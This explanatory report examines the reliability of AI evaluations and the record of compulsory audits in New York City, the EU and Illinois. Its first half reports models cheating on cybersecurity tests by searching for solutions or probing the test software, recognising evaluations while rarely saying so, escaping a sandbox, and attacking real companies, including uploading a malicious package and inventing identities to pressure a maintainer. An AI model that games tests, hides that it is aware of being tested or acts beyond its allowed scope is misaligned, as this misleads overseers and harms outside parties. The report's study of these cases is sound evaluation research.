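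The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, in less than half of cases they described it as wrong. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results on models' abilities, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it cannot rule out cheating that it failed to notice.

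### Did the assessor draw out the model's full ability?

"Elicitation" means getting a model to show what it can do. Assessors may try different instructions, supply tools, or allow more time and attempts. If they do too little of this, a capable model looks weak.

The choice of questions can substantially change a test's results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of choosing the best set for each, understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The gap between the weakest and strongest models was only 0.13, so an error of 0.08 could easily change the models' ranking.

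Elicitation takes time, which outside assessors often lack. Irregular, the security-testing company that examined GPT-6 Astra, typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A criminal group trying to misuse the same model could spend months looking for better instructions. AISI also warns that faster releases may leave third-party evaluators too little time to check their results properly.

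How hard an assessor should try to improve a model's results depends on the claim being tested. An assessor who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should look for its best performance. For a hiring tool, typical performance matters more, and an assessor who spent weeks perfecting the instructions would report results that ordinary recruiters would not get.

### Had the model seen the questions before?

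If test questions appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which 60 have leaked. A model that answers all 60 correctly and gets half of the other 140 right will score 130 out of 200, or 65%, but only 50% on unfamiliar questions.

Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Both practices make it more likely that test questions have leaked into models' training data, because the material may have been online for years. These percentages do not measure how many questions leaked or how much scores rose as a result.

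Contamination can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Answers remembered from training would exaggerate the danger in a test of knowledge about biological weapons. A model might pass a test of whether it refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it on the requests the assessor uses, yet still answer similar ones.

Keeping test questions private helps, as in AVERI's encrypted test of Google's Gemini model. But an assessor who sends private questions through a developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer, and may need new questions for the next model. The answers also need to be private, because a model with internet access can look up a published solution during the test, even if it never saw the solution in training.

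### Do laboratory conditions match real use?

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. Fewer than a third of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. An artificial task can isolate one skill well, but a customer needs to know how the model handles incomplete instructions, unusual files and people who change their minds.

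Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Assessors who identify themselves, or whose questions sound like a researcher's, may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

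### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

If a model breaks into a well-built test network without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the assessor may also have given it poor instructions, too little time or a broken tool, or the model may have failed on purpose. A success can also be misleading, as METR's experience shows. The assessor can usually check a success by reading the transcript and repeating the test, but confirming that a model failed because it lacks the ability requires ruling out every other explanation.

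Chance adds a further limit, which assessors can calculate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone makes a certain kind of request. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

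When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an assessor runs n trials and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the assessor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

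The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. If an assessor writes ten requests and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. For ten clean trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 26%.

Rare failures are very hard to find. Irregular says that models attacked real systems by mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 300 runs would have a 3% chance of including at least one such attack. An assessor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and would still have to notice it.

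### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is even less reassuring if the model detected the test, and many models can distinguish tests from real conversations. In the study by Li and colleagues, scores for this ability ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

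These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they think about tests unprompted. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble the traffic any one company receives. The method also relies on models answering honestly.

Models do not always disclose that they have recognised an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An assessor who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

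*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) says that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. This probably refers to Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6. In a post on an AI safety forum, Ivanov quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests but often saw the model remark that it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much more without substantial further experiments.

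A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study which found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. That study used models with freely available weights, and recognition that a model does not state might matter more. In the passage that Ivanov quotes, Anthropic reports that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when the company suppressed one internal sign that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising them as tests.

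Systems that recognise a test could greatly reduce the confidence that a pass justifies. Suppose the honest assessor normally catches 70% of failing systems, but half of the systems it would have caught recognise the test and behave well. It now catches only 35%, and a pass should raise the confidence of a buyer who starts at 80% to about 85%, instead of 93%. The result is the same as if the assessor had turned half of its adverse findings into passes, although here nobody has been dishonest.

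Li and colleagues recommend that assessors report how easily a model can recognise each test alongside the model's results. If the model is likely to have recognised a test and the assessor cannot tell whether this affected the outcome, "inconclusive" is a more accurate verdict than "pass".

### The tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models attacked real organisations during several cybersecurity tests. The best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's own testing. The models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release. Most of the other cases involved outside assessors, and in those the models did not need to escape.

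| Developer of the models | Who was responsible for the test environment | Internet access | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | The models broke out | Entered Hugging Face's live systems |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Left on by mistake | Gained access to outside systems in four incidents |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Left on by mistake | Exploited a real website and used credentials found there |
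| Meta | Irregular | Left on by mistake | Hacked another company |
| Google | Irregular | Left on by mistake | Entered three companies' systems |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Allowed on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet |

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which required them to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

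In one exercise, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

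The matching name also caused trouble for other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in an Irregular test because the fictional target had the same domain name. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) says that an error by Meta's testing partner gave the model unintended internet access, and ComplexDiscovery identifies that partner as Irregular. Google confirmed its case in September, four months after it happened. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one instance and used credentials from a public repository in two others.

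Irregular says that the problem came from a single test scenario and that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's account. All three incidents involved an open internet connection, so correcting the company name alone would not have fixed the problem.

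The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) case differed because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026 and found unsanctioned behaviour in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

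Some of the institute's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope, which may have led the models to use forbidden methods. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some models also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. The institute was not monitoring the runs live. It discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security systems detected unusual traffic, and contained the incident within about an hour.

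### What assessors should require of themselves

None of the mistakes by Irregular and the AI Security Institute were exotic. An engineer could have checked whether a supposedly sealed machine could reach the internet before starting the test. Their reports and Anthropic's point to several basic requirements:

- test every route to the internet before a run, and allow only the connections the task needs;
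- compare fictional names with real domains each time, since someone may register a new one;
- agree in writing with the developer, and tell the model, which systems are in scope;
- confirm that the task has a permitted solution;
- monitor the run as it happens, with the power to stop it;
- decide beforehand who will warn the owners of any system a model attacks.

Developers share responsibility for this with assessors. Anthropic accepted that both it and its partner could have checked the connection and read the logs more thoroughly. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore assume that the other had dealt with a risk.

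Because Irregular worked for four of the biggest developers, one faulty environment affected them all. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk, but the shortage of qualified assessors makes that difficult. Developers can also set security standards for their assessors, as Anthropic has since done for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Such standards are reasonable, but an independent body should write a common set, because a developer could use its own rules to exclude an assessor it disliked.

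Stricter controls may make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. AISI now plans to justify such access case by case and restrict it more precisely, which seems better than banning it. Mistakes will still happen, as the set-up error in AISI's Zero Energy test showed, but they are much less dangerous on a sealed network.

The incidents also exposed gaps in earlier safety tests. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the PyPI case that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test does not show how they would behave on the real internet.

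### Do two assessors reach the same verdict?

Comparing separate reports by two competent assessors on the same system would show how much the findings depend on the assessor. Financial regulators and the researchers in Gujarat made this kind of check, but there seems to be no comparable published study of AI assessors, so the available evidence is indirect.

The most relevant figure comes from Bean and colleagues, who had two experts independently review 46 of the papers in their study. The experts' average agreement was 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, this corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The experts were classifying papers with a shared list of questions, so assessors who choose their own tests and decide for themselves how serious a problem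 is would probably agree less often.

From the same METR data on GPT-5.6 Sol, two honest teams with different rules on cheating could have reported time horizons that differed by a factor of about 24. But Irregular and the AI Security Institute, using different tests, both found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Assessors may find it easier to agree on which of two models is more capable than on exactly how capable either is.

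Judgements about a model's motives are less stable. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it judged the same incidents more harshly, finding that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It also said it had relied too heavily on the models' own account. Anthropic had earlier praised the research model for stopping its attack, but when it reran the model from points in that transcript, the model usually continued, so the single good run had given the wrong impression.

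Anthropic changed its mind because it had done more work, which is a good reason. But an outside assessor with a few days and one set of transcripts might have stopped at the first verdict. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate the incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

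### Are the methods falling behind?

There is good evidence that some tests are becoming too easy for AI models. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, a range where METR considers its measurements unstable. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to write, and each may become too easy soon after it is written.

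Models' awareness that they are being tested may be harder to deal with. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) says that it increasingly affects black-box tests for deception and similar behaviour, and the measurements support this diagnosis. Apollo wants deeper access, but experts disagree about what else might work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to observe models when the models do not think they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and assessors probably need to sample real interactions and also look for new problems in advance.

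The more hopeful reply is that much of the unreliability comes from ordinary bad practice, which other sciences have learned to reduce. Standard protocols would let readers compare results from different assessors. With preregistration, assessors write down their methods and scoring rules before they see any results, so they cannot choose the rule that gives the most convenient answer. In replication, a second team repeats the work to check the result.

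Some of this is already possible with few resources. Li and colleagues have released their software and data so that others can repeat their measurements. Jonnalagadda (2026) preregistered several experiments on models' awareness of being tested, including a replication of one of his own results, for *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*. The report is a draft, but he is its only author, which shows that preregistration does not require a large institution. Assessors could also report how uncertain their results are.

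These reforms would have helped METR only partly. If it had committed in advance to counting cheating as failure, 11.3 hours would clearly have been the official result, but we still wouldn't know what GPT-5.6 Sol could do if it had attempted every task honestly. Developers can also train for a standard test more easily as more assessors use it, so assessors should publish the rules but keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

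Replication is best at catching errors that differ between teams, such as a faulty script or an unlucky sample. It will not expose a model that recognises the test and behaves well for both teams. A second team is therefore most useful when it designs its own test of the same claim, preferably with different access to the model.

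## How have compulsory audits worked where they were tried first?

Even good tests don't protect people if companies can skip them or hide the results, so some governments have made audits compulsory. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Under both laws the company chooses and pays its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there, but the two laws' records look very different.

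### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day.

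New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40% and an interview at 60% could therefore fall outside the law, while a competitor using the same software with the weights reversed would be covered.

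The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 240 men and 136 women. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.34 ÷ 0.40 = 0.85. If the tool had advanced only 120 women, their rate would be 30% and the ratio 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

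Some tools score each candidate and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

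Audits must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules specify little beyond the calculations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

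### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law four months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students checked 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

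| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool at all, might have decided that its tool was outside the law's definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit and be hiding it. Outsiders could not distinguish these cases, and the law gave them no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

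The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's practice, but nobody knows whether the human recruiters who took over were less biased than the tools.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) suggested that hiring tools are less fair than these figures imply. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but they could not establish why.

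An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it, because a rejected applicant could use the published figures in a discrimination case. The city can fine an employer up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, more than the $365,000 one company paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case over algorithmic hiring bias. Hiding an audit therefore makes financial sense only if the city is unlikely to impose the fine.

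### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but they have published their data and code for others to check.

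In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because a report can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. The larger collection also shows that many auditors recorded unflattering results and that some employers published them.

The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor compares every group with the most selected group, as the law's definition requires. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit provided no information about how the tool treats anyone. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so readers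 often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that had posted it.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose another 100 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 136 ÷ 500, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.68. If they were all women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 236 ÷ 500, or 47%, and the ratio would rise to 1.18, making women the favoured group.

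Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unrealistic because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Even at 28%, a reader can't treat a published ratio of 0.85 as settled.

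Companies still made bold claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### What the city did about it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had little capacity to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had been given no new resources for the job. It had received few complaints and was taking "an education-first approach".

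The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants who never learn that software screened them have no reason to complain.

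The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results. These companies had all published audits, so they were probably not the worst offenders.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the agency had no power to investigate proactively, which would make the law responsible for any failure to do so. The Comptroller found instead that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the agency had rarely used it.

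In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. These recommendations mattered most, because applicants have little basis for a complaint when an employer hides its audit. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

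The agency has since become stronger. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. These signs are promising, but in August 2026 Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described tighter enforcement of Local Law 144 as a possibility. A fine against an employer that had concealed an audit would be much better evidence of change.

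### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The DSA's audit rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, so a company cannot decide for itself that the rules do not apply. Auditors check whether each service has met its legal duties, including handling complaints about illegal content, explaining how its recommendation system chooses what people see, and assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. The Commission's detailed audit rules give auditors "a special role" in assessing compliance early on.

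Under the DSA, each company must hire and pay an auditor at least once a year. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* lists the conditions on independence, which include a ban on auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the matters they are auditing. Fees may not depend on the result. A firm may audit the same company for up to ten years in a row, while Gujarat set the limit at three years and still had false reports. Auditors have a legal right to access the company's data and premises, which auditors in New York do not have. If the report is not fully positive, the company must explain in writing what it will do about the findings, and both documents are published with confidential material removed.

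All 19 services subject to the first round published a report. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, written by staff of the accountancy firm KPMG, 18 of the 19 received an adverse or qualified opinion. This is striking because the companies being audited paid the auditors, and it contrasts with the many favourable ratios in New York.

The figure mixes serious failures with smaller ones, because a qualified opinion can mean that a company complied except in a few respects. Nearly every company got a bad result, so the overall opinion does little to help readers tell a careless platform from a conscientious one, and they have to look at the findings on each duty. The figure also doesn't show how often auditors declined to give an opinion on a particular duty, which the law allows if they explain why.

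DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), based on most of the first-round reports, lists "illegitimate audit gaps" among five structural faults. It also finds that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially risks from the recommendation systems that select what hundreds of millions of people see.

Some of the reports disclosed that the platforms had defined their own benchmarks for compliance. For example, the DSA requires platforms to process notices about illegal content in a "timely" manner but doesn't specify a number of days. If a platform defines "timely" as within ten days, an auditor might confirm that it met this target 97% of the time. That finding may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether ten days is fast enough for a threat of violence. Disclosing the benchmark at least lets regulators and critics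 challenge it.

The reports have also been useful for comparing platforms. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used them to compare how social media platforms let influencers declare that a post is an advertisement, which outsiders would otherwise find hard to do.

The second round of audits covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Much of the comparison between companies comes from KPMG, which sells assurance, so independent academic work is especially valuable. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined what selected reports said about profiling children, recommendation systems and advertising based on sensitive data. They wrote that, more than a year after the first audits appeared, little was known about how well the audits ensure compliance.

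### Are these audits a ritual?

These problems seem to fit an argument that Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made in *The Audit Society* (1997). He examined the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and argued that auditing can become a "ritual of verification", which comforts people without giving them much knowledge of what they care about.

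His argument runs roughly as follows. The quality of teaching or medical care is hard to check directly, so auditors check what they can, often the organisation's own records and control systems. Organisations then produce more records for auditors to check, whether or not the underlying work improves. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an audit was good, so they judge it by whether the auditor followed the accepted procedure. When a scandal shows that an audit missed something important, people call for more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing was the right tool.

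Much of New York's record fits this description. The law required an easily calculated ratio instead of an answer to the harder question of whether a tool is fair. Someone could feed random numbers into the formula and still produce a document that looked like an audit. Vendors used such documents to reassure customers, and the city was also reassured after reviewing 32 companies.

But Power's account of auditing as a comforting ritual does not fit the cases where auditors found low ratios and employers kept the results from the public. Those audits produced knowledge, because employers would have had nothing to hide if the only product had been comfort.

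The European reports are even harder to call comforting, since almost all of them were negative. Power's argument applies better to what the auditors avoided. As he would predict, they had difficulty with systemic risk, which has no agreed measure. A long report on dozens of checkable duties could make a platform look thoroughly examined even if nobody has properly assessed whether its recommendations harm children.

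His last point, that failure leads to more auditing, is the hardest to test. Gerchick and colleagues responded to New York's bad audits with ten recommendations for better ones, which is the reaction he describes. But if every proposed reform counts as further proof of ritual, no evidence could count against the theory. A fairer test is whether a specific reform would let readers learn something they could not learn before.

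### What better law could mend

Defenders of compulsory audits can reply that New York's failures came from a narrow law, too much discretion for employers and weak enforcement, all of which legislators can change. The European record supports them on discretion, because once the Commission decided which companies were covered, every one of them published a report and null compliance disappeared.

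New York could get a similar result without designating employers one by one. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the output. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep all the audits in one public place. An employer that used a covered tool without a registered audit would then clearly be in breach, though inspectors would still have to find employers who denied using one.

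Requiring a minimum impact ratio would be riskier. It would stop employers from publishing a terrible result and carrying on as before, but it would also give people a reason to adjust the figures until they pass, as auditors in Gujarat did. New York would need someone to recheck a sample of audits against the original data before relying on a minimum.

Employers also need a reason not to hide bad results. Some legal protection for those that publish a low ratio and then fix the problem might help, provided that applicants who had already suffered discrimination could still sue. Connecticut has taken a small step in this direction with a new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027. The law borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of audits. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when deciding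 discrimination claims. This rewards testing, but applicants may never see the results because employers have no duty to publish them.

A better statute would not fix every fault. Legislators can order an audit of systemic risk, but they cannot supply a reliable way to measure it when researchers have not agreed on one. New York's subject is easier because selection rates can at least be counted, and because most employers rent their tools from a much smaller number of vendors. Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors behind the 44 reports. The city could therefore allow employers to use only tools whose vendors had opened their systems and data to an auditor, and ask each employer to add the selection rates from its own hiring. This would give auditors the access they now lack and show applicants figures for the job they had applied for.

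## What do the new laws on auditing frontier AI require?

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI companies above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. These thresholds make it clearer who is covered than New York City's audit law did, which let employers decide for themselves whether it applied to their hiring tools. No other US state requires yearly outside audits of frontier AI companies yet. California has written rules for auditors but hasn't required any audits, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would override state laws. The European Union requires outside checks in some cases and lets companies assess themselves in others.

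### Which companies Illinois covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but neither state requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

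Under the Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the Act applies. The audit duty falls only on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

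These thresholds leave a company little room to argue that it is exempt, but they are rough measures of danger. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, no matter how capable its model was.

From 1 January 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

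- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

Biased hiring and addiction to chatbots are therefore outside the scope of the audit.

The yearly audits also begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the rest of the law starts to take effect a year earlier. The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

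### Checking a company's promises or testing its models

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that deals with frameworks and audits, including whether it followed its own framework. This is different from testing whether the company's models are safe.

Suppose a company promises to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if the model answers more than 40 correctly. The model answers 30 correctly, and the right executive approves the release. An auditor who checks the test records and the approval can accurately report that the company kept its promise. But the questions might have missed the hardest steps in making a weapon, or the staff might have failed to draw out the model's full ability. An assessor who used better questions might find that the model was dangerous, and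 both reports would be correct.

A company that promises ten tests and runs nine might get a worse audit result than a company that promises one test and runs it, even if the second company's model is more dangerous. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. Platforms in Europe had a similar freedom when they set their own benchmarks for audits under the Digital Services Act.

The Illinois Act limits this freedom. A framework must cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models in-house. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Critics can also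 read the published framework and object to weak promises.

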